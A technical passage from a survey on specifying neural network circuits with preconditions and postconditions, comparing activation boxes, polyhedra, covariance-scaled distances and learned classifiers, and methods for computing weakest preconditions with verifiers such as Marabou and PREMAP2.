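An on/off pattern loses the information that some activations carry in their magnitude, which is a more serious problem than a missing margin. For example, a circuit that counts brackets has to pass on a quantity, and knowing only that the relevant activation is positive doesn't tell us whether one bracket is open or three.

The size of a neuron's activation can also separate the neuron's different meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) ties concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation rather than to the whole neuron. Intervening only within a range still manipulated the target concept and did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the neuron.

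Many recent language models don't use ReLU. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The result can be positive or negative and is rarely exactly zero, so a plain on/off mark has no obvious meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied such neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

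This suggests describing such neurons as strongly positive, strongly negative, or near zero, with a numerical threshold for each. The 2.9 percent is an average over text, though, so it doesn't bound the worst case within the "near zero" band. A proof must allow for every value in the band and for all the neurons in it at once.

### Boxes and mixed coordinates

A box gives each activation a minimum and a maximum. Checking a vector of n activations takes 2n comparisons. Boxes are the input regions that verifiers handle most easily, and they are about as readable as a precondition can be. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to fit boxes inside the more complicated regions of their drone network, choosing the box with the greatest total side length that also held many recorded inputs. One box covers intruders 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, with ranges for one angle and the drone's own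 speed, and fixed values for the other angle and the intruder's speed. For these inputs, the network should advise "clear of conflict". Aviation experts could assess such statements and confirmed several. Each box built this way needs no new proof because it lies inside a region that implies the postcondition.

An analyst who starts from recorded activations instead draws the box around them, and the box then includes points that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, although they study patching rather than contracts. In patching, researchers insert part of one prompt's activation vector into another's and watch how the output changes. The patched vector may be one that no prompt would produce.

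They prove this first for a disc. Suppose the natural activations of some class are two-dimensional and fill a disc with centre m and radius r. The points m + (r, 0) and m + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives m + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc even though each of its coordinates occurs in a natural activation.

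The only sets that escape this problem are those that already contain every combination of their coordinates' values. To see why, pick any value that each coordinate takes somewhere in the set. For each coordinate, find a natural vector with the chosen value there, and patch these values in one at a time. If patching never leaves the set, the final vector must be in it too, whatever values one picked. Grant and colleagues conclude that among convex shapes only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are safe. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes all fail. (A regular grid of points also survives, but it isn't convex.)

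A box around natural activations is exact only if the activations vary independently of one another. They rarely do, since they come from the same text and share a normalisation scale, so the box usually admits combinations that never occur. The excess grows quickly with the number of activations. A disc fills 79 percent of the smallest square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25 percent of its box.

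Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move vectors from the natural ones, all in language models from the Llama family:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average vectors of two conditions. They applied it in 100 contexts at four token positions each.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a vector from a small number of learned features. They replaced 2,000 vectors with their reconstructions.
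- Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search) learns new axes for the activation space, so that one group of axes represents a chosen variable, and swaps that group between prompts. They compared 1,000 such vectors with natural ones.

They measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the vectors of one group to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural vectors exceeded the distance between two groups of natural vectors. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid. The measurements also come from whole activation vectors in dense models. A compact circuit reads far fewer numbers, so its box may contain proportionally fewer impossible combinations.

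Correct behaviour is weak evidence that a network's activations are natural. In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained one alignment for correct behaviour and another to keep the altered vectors close to natural ones. Both were more than 99 percent accurate, although the distance from natural vectors along the two dimensions that mattered was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Accuracy differed only when they applied alignments to new classes, where those with greater distances during training tended to be less accurate.

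### When an unnatural combination does harm

Some unnatural vectors cause no trouble. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v has no effect on the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless, and extend the idea to any change that leaves a chosen computation's output the same. In one of their examples, an activation affects the output only through its sign. If it varies together with another activation, swapping in a value from a different prompt can create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the behaviour stays the same as long as the sign does.

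They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a "hidden pathway", meaning a part of the network that is silent on all natural vectors. They give a small example in which four activations produce a score, and a positive score means class A:

score = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + max(0, h₂ − 0.5) + max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score zero. Mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B vector to turn it into class A. Applied to (0, 0, 1, 0), it produces a score of 0.5, but the whole score comes from the third term, which is zero for all four natural vectors. A researcher who looked only at the result would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the model's normal mechanism.

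A box around the four natural vectors excludes this patched vector, because h₄ = −0.5 is out of range. But the box contains (1, 1, 1, 0), which mixes the two class A vectors. All three terms are positive for this vector, and its score is 2, four times the highest score of any natural vector. So the bound "class A vectors score at most 0.5" holds for every natural vector but fails for some vectors in the box.

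A patched vector can also cause harm that appears only when something else changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and an extra context number. The network assigns the patched vector to class A when the context number is below 0.75 and to the third class when it is above. It never assigns natural vectors to the third class when the number is below 1. A test at a context of 0.5 would miss this difference. A contract has the same problem when the circuit runs inside the full network, where inputs missing from the circuit diagram vary with the text.

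Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones. A contract makes the question more definite because its claim is the postcondition. Admitting an impossible combination of activations is harmless if the postcondition holds there, and may even allow a shorter precondition. If the postcondition fails there, the combination is harmful because the analyst must narrow the box and lose real cases, weaken the guarantee, or describe the activations in some other way.

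### Restricting how activations vary together

In the four-activation example, the single linear inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ h₃ + h₄ is enough to keep the hidden pathway inactive, because it makes the third term zero. All four natural vectors satisfy this inequality, but (1, 1, 1, 0) does not.

The simplest conditions of this kind bound the difference between two activations. They suit attention well because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. In one invented 256-token prompt for the quotation circuit, the detector's score is 9 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. In another of the same length, the scores are 12 and 3. The mark gets 97 percent of the attention in both cases. But the smallest box containing both prompts also includes a score of 9 at the mark and 3 elsewhere, which gives the mark only 61 percent. Requiring the mark's score to exceed every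 other score by at least 8.5 guarantees the mark at least 95 percent of the attention in prompts of up to 256 tokens, and both prompts meet this condition.

A general polyhedron is defined by any finite list of linear inequalities, each with its own weights. Linear-programming verifiers can add these inequalities to their other constraints, and checking a vector takes about n multiplications per inequality. The smallest polyhedron around a set of recorded vectors excludes most of the mixed combinations that a box includes. But it may have an enormous number of faces, even for a few dozen activations, so an analyst would choose a few inequalities that matter for the postcondition.

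Polyhedra are still convex, so they contain every point between any two of their points. The midpoint of the two natural class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero and is not in class A. The toy quotation circuit has the same problem. If natural values of c lie near 3 and −3, any convex region that contains both kinds of mark also contains c = 0, where the circuit has no preference, so no convex precondition can cover both marks and guarantee a margin. Using a separate region for each mark and proving the contract once for each solves this.

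Another approach is to measure how far a vector x lies from the average μ of the recorded vectors, relative to how they usually vary. With Σ for their covariance matrix, the condition is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) ≤ r.

This is the Mahalanobis distance, and the vectors that satisfy the condition form an ellipsoid. Suppose that for double marks the detector d and the classifier c both average 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and have a correlation of 0.95 (again, invented numbers). At the points (3, 3) and (3, 1.5), every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so a box, which bounds each coordinate separately, can't capture that the second point is much more unusual. The Mahalanobis distance is about 1.5 for the first point and 9.5 for the second, because d and c almost always rise and fall together.

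Using one ellipsoid for both types of mark would be a bad mistake, because its centre would be at c = 0 and the vector on which the toy circuit fails most clearly would count as the most typical. Checking the distance takes around n² multiplications, and estimating Σ requires considerably more recorded vectors than there are activations. Verifiers that accept only linear constraints can't use the quadratic condition directly, but one can enclose the ellipsoid in a polyhedron and prove the contract for that larger region.

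The most flexible option is a classifier trained to tell acceptable vectors from unacceptable ones. It can describe curved or disconnected regions, and checking a vector takes one run of the classifier. If the classifier is a small network built from operations the verifier supports, one can attach it to the circuit and try to prove that, for every vector, either the classifier rejects it or the postcondition holds. But such a precondition is hard to read, and the classifier may accept vectors far from anything in its training data.

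A trained classifier may detect more than a simple threshold would. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The test concerned detection rather than proof, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy an analyst may give up for a readable precondition.

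The table compares the options for the toy circuit, using the double mark wherever a concrete example helps.

| Form | Example | Cost of checking n activations | Use in a verifier | Unwanted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off pattern | c > 0 and d > 0 | n comparisons | Straightforward | Values of the wrong size, such as c = 0.01 |
| Box | c and d each between 1.5 and 3 | 2n comparisons | Easiest case | Mixed combinations, such as d = 3 with c = 1.5 |
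| Difference bounds | The box, with c and d at most 0.2 apart | Up to about n² comparisons | Linear constraints | Odd combinations of three or more activations |
| General polyhedron | Any list of linear inequalities | About n multiplications per inequality | Linear constraints; slower with many | Points between separate groups |
| Covariance-scaled distance | Distance from the average at most 3 | About n² multiplications | Needs quadratic constraints or an enclosing polyhedron | Points between groups, or inside a curve in the data |
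| Learned classifier | Classifier's score above a cut-off | One run of the classifier | Only for small, supported classifiers | Hard to predict |

### Whether single neurons are the right coordinates

Thresholds and boxes treat activations one at a time, so they are readable only if individual activations mean something. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons in ordinary language models usually mix unrelated concepts, though work published in late 2026 challenges this. If neurons do mix concepts, a range for one neuron would have no clear interpretation, and an analyst would have to restrict learned combinations of neurons instead.

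*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable if one treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single job. The change from earlier estimates is still large. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

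In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The contexts have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name, so an analyst relying on it would misidentify the intended set of activations.

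Circuit research suggests something similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

These results make it more plausible to write a precondition neuron by neuron, with a separate range for each sign, but they don't make such a precondition short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that must be kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. The findings are about MLP neurons,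 whereas the classifier and detector signals in the quotation circuit travel along channels of the residual stream.

A more basic difficulty is that a neuron does more than its main function. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes much the same point in the Hindustan Times article, saying that one may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. An explanation may be good enough if it is right for nearly all strong activations, but a contract also covers the weak activations and the rare second function, unless its precondition excludes them.

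## Deriving the precondition from data and from the weights

After choosing the form of a precondition, an analyst must still choose its numbers. For a box, these are the endpoints of each range. The analyst can get the numbers from data, by running the network on many inputs and describing the activations that reach the circuit. The numbers can also come from the weights, since the analyst can sometimes calculate which inputs to the circuit give the required output.

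A circuit with two inputs shows how the two approaches can disagree. (All the numbers for this circuit are invented.) It computes

y = 2·ReLU(a − b) − 1,

and its postcondition is y ≥ 1. Suppose that a ranged from 2 to 4 and b from 0 to 3 in the recorded data, and that y was at least 1 every time. The obvious precondition is the box around these values. But the box contains the point (2, 3), where a − b is −1, the ReLU outputs zero and y = −1. The contract is false, although nothing in the data contradicts it.

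Working backwards from the postcondition gives a different condition. For y to be at least 1, ReLU(a − b) must be at least 1, which holds exactly when a − b ≥ 1, so this is the weakest precondition. It also admits points far from any in the data, such as (10, 2) and (−5, −7), where an analyst may not know whether a and b still mean anything.

### From recorded activations to a proved rule

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that covers the whole route from recorded activations to a proof. It extends the 2019 work on on/off patterns to thresholds at any value. The user supplies a trained network, a postcondition and a dataset, and the tool takes six steps:

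1. It runs the network on every input and records the activations at one layer, usually a fully connected layer near the output.
2. It labels each record according to the postcondition. For an image classifier, the label can be the predicted class if the prediction is right, and a special code if it is wrong.
3. It fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations. Every branch compares one activation with a threshold, so each path through the tree is a list of conditions such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6".
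4. It keeps only the pure paths, on which all the training records have the same label. The number of records on a path is its support.
5. It tests each rule on separate data. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that have the right label, and recall is the share of inputs with that label that satisfy the rule.
6. It takes the rule with the most support for a given label and tries to prove it with Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

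Recall is close to what this reference calls coverage. In the sixth step, Marabou doesn't check the rule exactly as it appears in the tree. Prophecy draws two boxes around the training inputs that satisfy the rule, one in input space and one in the layer's activation space. For each rival class, Marabou then searches for an input in the first box whose activations lie in the second and for which the rival gets a higher score. If no such input exists, the rule holds against that rival.

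If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the activation box to the values of a single supporting input. If that fails too, it shrinks the input box to the same single input. This last attempt always succeeds, so the procedure always ends. But the resulting contract may cover only one image, which the network has already classified, and would then have no practical use.

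The examples use a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. A rule for the digit 5 has twelve conditions on the ten neurons of the last layer. It held for 4,332 training images and had 100 percent precision and 78 percent recall on test images. Marabou proved the rule against all nine other digits in 15 seconds.

Much of this speed comes from the choice of layer. The ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits, so almost no network is left between the precondition and the postcondition. The proof applies only within the boxes around the training images. These boxes matter because the rule alone admits activation vectors for which the network would choose 9, since it requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 but allows the score for 9 to reach 2,664.

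Another rule, for the digit 2, restricts the on/off states of 15 neurons one layer earlier. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved the rule against six of the nine other digits, 4 to 9, and ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. This is still a contract, but with the weaker postcondition that the network will not classify the image as any of those six digits. The rule's test recall was only 18 percent. In both cases, the proof concerns the digit the network predicts. A solver can't check whether the image really shows that digit.

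Gopinath and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They took 400 pictures of cars and trucks that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong, and recorded 263,168 activations for each picture. A rule for correct classification, with six conditions, had a precision of 100 percent on the training data and 67 percent on the test data. For a misclassification rule, precision fell from 100 to 36 percent. The reported percentages match a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect cases, where accepting every picture would also have given a precision of 67 percent. These results suggest that the rules are not promising, although Gopinath and colleagues consider them so.

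When a decision tree is fitted to hundreds of thousands of activations from only a few hundred examples, it can easily separate the training data by luck. A disentangled circuit suits this method better because it reads few activations, which leaves fewer possible splits that are meaningless.

### Patterns shared by a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use simpler statistics and no decision tree. For each class, they count how often each neuron is on across the training images. The class's pattern, which they call a neural activation pattern, includes a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of those images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share.

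With δ = 1, the pattern contains only the neurons that have the same state for every training image in the class. Lowering δ adds neurons with a few exceptions, which makes the pattern more restrictive. Adding up the results for the ten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images gives:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
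| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Allowing exceptions of 1 percent per neuron excludes more than a fifth of the images, because different images are exceptions at different neurons. A precondition with many separate ranges has the same problem. If an analyst removes outliers by trimming 1 percent of the values from each of 50 activations, the precondition may exclude far more than 1 percent of the real cases.

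At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. This proof is stronger than Prophecy's proof for the digit 5 because it isn't limited to a box around the training data. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of ones, or 84 percent. Most earlier work proved only that the label stays the same in a small neighbourhood of a given training image. Geng and colleagues report that such neighbourhoods covered none of the test images, because two images of the same digit differ by much more than the changes those proofs allow.

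They also checked whether an image could follow the patterns of two digits at once. At δ = 1 they constructed such an image for every pair of digits, but at δ = 0.99 they proved that none exists. The method was less successful on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where no pattern with δ = 1 exists. Each proof there covered only the neighbourhood of a single image and one rival class. With δ = 0.9 and a neighbourhood ten times as wide as usual, Marabou proved three of seven cases.

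These patterns include neurons from every layer, some close to the output. This is acceptable for a statement about a whole network, but a circuit's precondition should concern what enters the circuit. A condition on the circuit's internal neurons can be checked only after most of the circuit has run, and it can't serve as a requirement on another component.

### Splitting a long proof in the middle

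A pattern at an inner layer can also make another proof easier. To show that every input in a region A leads to an output in B, one can look for a pattern σ at a middle layer and prove two shorter statements:

- every input in A produces activations that fit σ;
- all activations that fit σ lead to an output in B.

The first statement shows that the earlier layers always satisfy the precondition of the second, which is a contract for the later layers. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system from which they took their fifth-layer pattern. They used that same pattern for three known requirements under which the network must advise "clear of conflict".

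The solver Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove the first requirement directly. All 195 training inputs in the requirement's region fitted the pattern, but the pattern alone didn't guarantee the right advice. That took a stricter pattern, which fixes the on/off states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proof that this stricter pattern guarantees the right advice took 5 minutes. A second proof, which took 2 minutes, showed that every input in the region fits the stricter pattern, even though it is so specific.

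For the other two requirements, the pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs in one region and 256 of 441 in the other. They therefore proved the covered part and the remainder separately, splitting the work into many parallel jobs. The longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes for one requirement, where a direct proof had timed out after 12 hours, and 1 hour 30 minutes for the other, where a direct proof had taken 5 hours. These times are for single jobs, so total computation fell by less.

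For a circuit inside a language model, the first statement is harder to establish because it requires a proof about all the layers before the circuit and every permitted text. Without that proof, the analyst knows only how often recorded activations satisfy the precondition.

### Calculating the weakest precondition exactly

A precondition calculated from the weights holds even at points nobody has tried, which no amount of data can guarantee. The calculation works backwards one step at a time, as it did for the two-line program max(0, 2x + 1). Loops make this calculation undecidable for ordinary programs, as *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) notes, but a neural network has no loops.

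Networks made of ReLUs and linear maps are piecewise linear. Each on/off pattern of the neurons defines a polytope, a region with flat faces, on which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this to calculate weakest preconditions exactly. Its algorithm finds all the polytopes and the formula for each. Within a polytope, a postcondition made of linear inequalities on the outputs becomes linear inequalities on the inputs. The weakest precondition is the union of the resulting regions.

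The method is applied to two-dimensional slices of the input space. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, it can fix everything except the intruder's position and map the network's advice at each position in seconds. One such map shows a band behind and to the left of the drone where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. A weakest precondition describes what the network does, so it can also reveal advice the network's designers wouldn't want.

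With more inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Solving the problem exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still gives this as the reason recent methods use approximations.

### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation of the weakest precondition lies entirely inside it. Every point in the approximation satisfies the postcondition, so using it as the precondition keeps the contract true. An outer approximation contains the whole weakest precondition and possibly other points where the postcondition may fail, so it is not safe to use. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the empty set is also an inner approximation, so a safe precondition can still be vacuous.

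The standard way to calculate both kinds is to replace each bend in the network with two straight lines, one below it and one above. In the two-input circuit, write z for a − b. On the observed box, z lies between −1 and 4, so the ReLU may be on or off. For any α from 0 to 1,

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8·(z + 1).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Substituting each line into the formula for y gives:

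- With α = 0.5, the lower line gives y ≥ z − 1. Requiring a − b ≥ 2 therefore guarantees y ≥ 1, and this is an inner approximation.
- With α = 1, it gives y ≥ 2z − 1. The requirement becomes a − b ≥ 1, which is the weakest precondition itself.
- The upper line gives y ≤ 1.6z + 0.6, so y can reach 1 only if a − b ≥ 0.25. This is an outer approximation.

The point (2, 1.5) satisfies the outer approximation a − b ≥ 0.25, but y is 0 there, so a contract with that precondition would be false.

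When the approximations are too loose, a program can split the region at the bend, z = 0. For negative z, y is always −1 and no point qualifies. For z ≥ 0, y equals 2z − 1 exactly, so the inner and outer approximations coincide. In a larger network, each split removes the approximation error from one neuron, and the program repeats the split for the neurons that matter most.

Outer approximations can also be used to rule out inputs, since every point outside one violates the postcondition. If the set of failures is approximated from outside instead, every point outside that approximation satisfies the postcondition, so those points form a safe precondition. *BernBRS* (2026) shows one way to compute outer approximations. It passes ranges of values backwards through the network, one layer at a time, and intersects them with the ranges from a forward pass. If an intersection is empty, no input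 in the region can produce the specified output.

### What current methods can handle

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced an algorithm that builds an inner approximation from disjoint polytopes. *PREMAP* (2024) covers both inner and outer approximations. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, PREMAP2, which chooses its splits better and tightens the bounds of earlier layers after each split. Users can stop PREMAP2 at any point and still have a valid approximation, although perhaps a small one.

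PREMAP2 was tested on traffic-sign classifiers. Each task was to find which of all possible colourings of a small rectangular patch in one image leave the prediction unchanged. The goal was an inner approximation covering at least 90 percent of those colourings within ten minutes. PREMAP2 achieved this in 85 percent of cases for a network with three layers of 300 neurons, and in 70 percent for a convolutional network whose first layer has 28,800 activations. The original PREMAP achieved it in 50 and 36 percent, respectively. Outer approximations were easier, with 94 percent finished for both networks.

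A circuit with a dozen nodes is tiny by comparison, so its size shouldn't be an obstacle. Its operations may be, because attention and normalisation aren't piecewise linear.

Some backward calculation through attention can be done by hand. In the quotation circuit, let Δⱼ be the opening mark's score minus token j's score. The mark receives at least 95 percent of the attention exactly when exp(−Δⱼ), summed over all the other tokens, is at most 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. This is the weakest precondition for the attention step, but for a 256-token prompt it is a bound on a sum of 255 exponentials.

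The earlier requirement that each Δⱼ be at least 8.5, which is about ln(255 × 19), is a simpler inner approximation made of linear inequalities. It excludes some prompts that would have been fine, such as one in which a single token scores 5 below the mark and all the others score at least 12 below it.

These methods usually measure coverage by volume, which can be misleading for a contract. An approximation could include 90 percent of the volume but miss most of the points that real inputs produce. Björklund and colleagues let users weight inputs so that likely ones count for more. But PREMAP2 still draws its samples uniformly, so it needs very many samples for a reliable estimate if the important inputs occupy a very small part of the region.

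### Methods that accept some error

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present RF-ProVe, a method that gives up certainty to gain speed. It samples 20,000 inputs, trains many shallow decision trees on them, and takes the trees' pure leaves as candidate boxes. It then draws new points inside a candidate box and discards the box if any point fails.

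If less than a fraction R of a box satisfies the postcondition, n random points from the box all pass with probability below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to an acceptable risk δ gives the number of points needed, n = ln δ / ln R. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this rounds up to 1,379 points.

On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds on average and produced 131 regions. PREMAP covered 90.8 percent of the weakest precondition with 15 regions in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe covered 90.5 percent with 15 boxes in 0.3 seconds, and 0.06 percent of their volume was wrong. On a harder control task, PREMAP covered 78.7 percent with 1,002 regions in 11 minutes, while RF-ProVe covered 90 percent with 136 boxes in about one minute, with an error of 0.3 percent.

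A contract with such a precondition is probably false, strictly speaking, because the boxes may contain counterexamples. The error rate is also a share of volume, so if real activations cluster in the faulty 0.3 percent, the contract could fail much more often than that in use. Still, a method like this could quickly find good candidates for a solver to check.

When Marzari and colleagues ran RF-ProVe without the second round of sampling, about 3.5 percent of the accepted volume was wrong on the two harder of three control tasks, even though every training sample in those boxes had passed. Prophecy's pure paths carry the same risk until a solver has checked them.

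Some work also uses the term "weakest precondition" without offering a guarantee. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) works backwards from a postcondition through each layer, inverting the weights with a least-squares solution. This gives a threshold for each input feature, and inputs that violate the thresholds too often count as untrustworthy. Across 29 models, the number of violations had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of wrong predictions.

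This may be useful as a warning signal, but separate thresholds can't express a condition on a combination of inputs. For the two-input circuit, the smallest least-squares solution of a − b = 1 is a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Treating these values as minimums for a and b would admit (2, 3), the same point where the observed box failed.

### Repairing the observed box

Deriving the precondition works best with both data and weights, because the data show which activations the contract should cover and the weights show where the postcondition fails among them. For the two-input circuit, the derivation starts from the observed box, where a ranges from 2 to 4 and b from 0 to 3, and its counterexample (2, 3).

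One repair is to shrink the range of b to [0, 1]. The smallest possible a − b is then 2 − 1 = 1, so y is at least 1 throughout the box. The other repair keeps the observed ranges and adds the requirement a − b ≥ 1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly bounds the sums and differences of pairs of neurons to exclude impossible combinations that a box includes.

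How much each repair gives up depends on how a and b vary together. Suppose the recorded points were spread evenly along the line from (2, 0) to (4, 3), so that b rises with a. The postcondition holds at all of them. The observed box has an area of 6, and the weakest precondition holds over an area of 4 within it.

| Precondition | True? | Safe area kept, out of 4 | Recorded points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
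| Observed box | No | 4, plus 2 that is unsafe | All |
| a in [2, 4], b in [0, 1] | Yes | 2 | One third |
| a in [2.5, 4], b in [0, 1.5] | Yes | 2.25 | One quarter |
| Four boxes in a staircase | Yes | 3.5 | Three quarters |
| Observed box with a − b ≥ 1 | Yes | 4 | All |

The box in the third row is the largest single safe box within the observed one, yet it contains fewer of the recorded points than the box in the second row. Choosing a box by volume alone can therefore produce a worse contract. The staircase combines the second row's box with three smaller ones along the diagonal boundary. It recovers most of the lost cases but needs four boxes to approximate one inequality.

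Prophecy wouldn't find this inequality, because every recorded point satisfies the postcondition and the tree has only one label to work with. Circuits that rarely fail at their task will tend to produce such data. An analyst can get examples of failure from the solver's counterexamples, or by sampling points throughout the observed box and running the circuit on them, which takes little compute for a small circuit. Gopinath and colleagues considered adding the counterexamples to the dataset and refitting the tree, but warned that this might take too many solver calls.

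Even with examples of failure, a tree that tests one activation at a time can only produce staircase-shaped boundaries. The weights show that the circuit first subtracts b from a, so if the analyst gives the tree a − b as an additional input, a single threshold is enough.

The observed ranges are also worth keeping, although a − b ≥ 1 guarantees the postcondition without them. They limit the contract to values for which the analyst has some evidence of what a and b mean. If later data contain a = 5, the analyst can widen the range without a new proof.

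The difference bound has one disadvantage that isn't in the table. If separate components supply a and b, each component's postcondition can bound its own output, and the two bounds together satisfy a box precondition. A bound on a − b depends on both outputs, so neither postcondition can guarantee it alone. The smaller box may then be the better choice, even though it excludes two thirds of the recorded cases.

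## Writing a postcondition that the next component can use

The two-input circuit works when a − b ≥ 1, so the parts of the network that supply a and b must guarantee this precondition. Likewise, the circuit's own postcondition is useful only if it guarantees what the next component requires.

### Kinds of postcondition

The simplest postcondition is a range for each output. In the toy quotation circuit, where s = 2c, if c is between 0.5 and 4, then s is between 1 and 8. Verifiers handle ranges easily, but a range doesn't relate the output to the input. If the precondition covers both kinds of quotation mark, c can also be between −4 and −0.5. The smallest single range for s is then −8 to 8, and a circuit that picks the wrong mark every time could still satisfy it.

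A postcondition that specifies the score's sign and a margin restores the connection. The toy circuit's original postcondition does this with a margin of 1. It rules out the wrong mark, and the margin leaves some room for other parts of the network to push the score in the wrong direction.

An analyst can also require the output to stay close to a stated function of the input. The attention head in the quotation circuit is supposed to copy the classifier's value from the opening mark, but it computes a weighted average of the values at all tokens. Suppose the precondition requires the mark to receive at least 95 percent of the attention and every value to lie between −4 and 4 (invented numbers). The other tokens then share at most 5 percent of the attention, and their values differ from the mark's by at most 8. The head's output is therefore within 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 of the mark's value.

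This guarantee also implies a sign and a margin, so if the mark's value is at least 0.5, the head's average is at least 0.1. Calculating the minimum directly gives a higher figure, 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.275. The first figure is lower because a single tolerance for all inputs, though easy to state, has to cover the largest possible error, 0.4, which can occur only when the mark's value is 4 or −4.

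*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) uses a closeness guarantee for networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. For every small change to the input image, each number in the output must stay within a tolerance β of the corresponding number in the original image. For image classifiers, the paper requires the label to stay the same under every small change. That postcondition compares two runs of one network and doesn't refer to the correct label.

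A postcondition can similarly compare the circuit with the full network, for example by requiring both to predict the same next token. This makes sense if the circuit is meant to explain the network, mistakes included, and it is why Zhang made vision circuits reproduce the model's own decisions. But it is of little use to a component that reads the circuit's output, because that component needs specific activation values, and matching the predicted token doesn't determine them. The postcondition would have to require the activations themselves to match the full network's within a stated tolerance.

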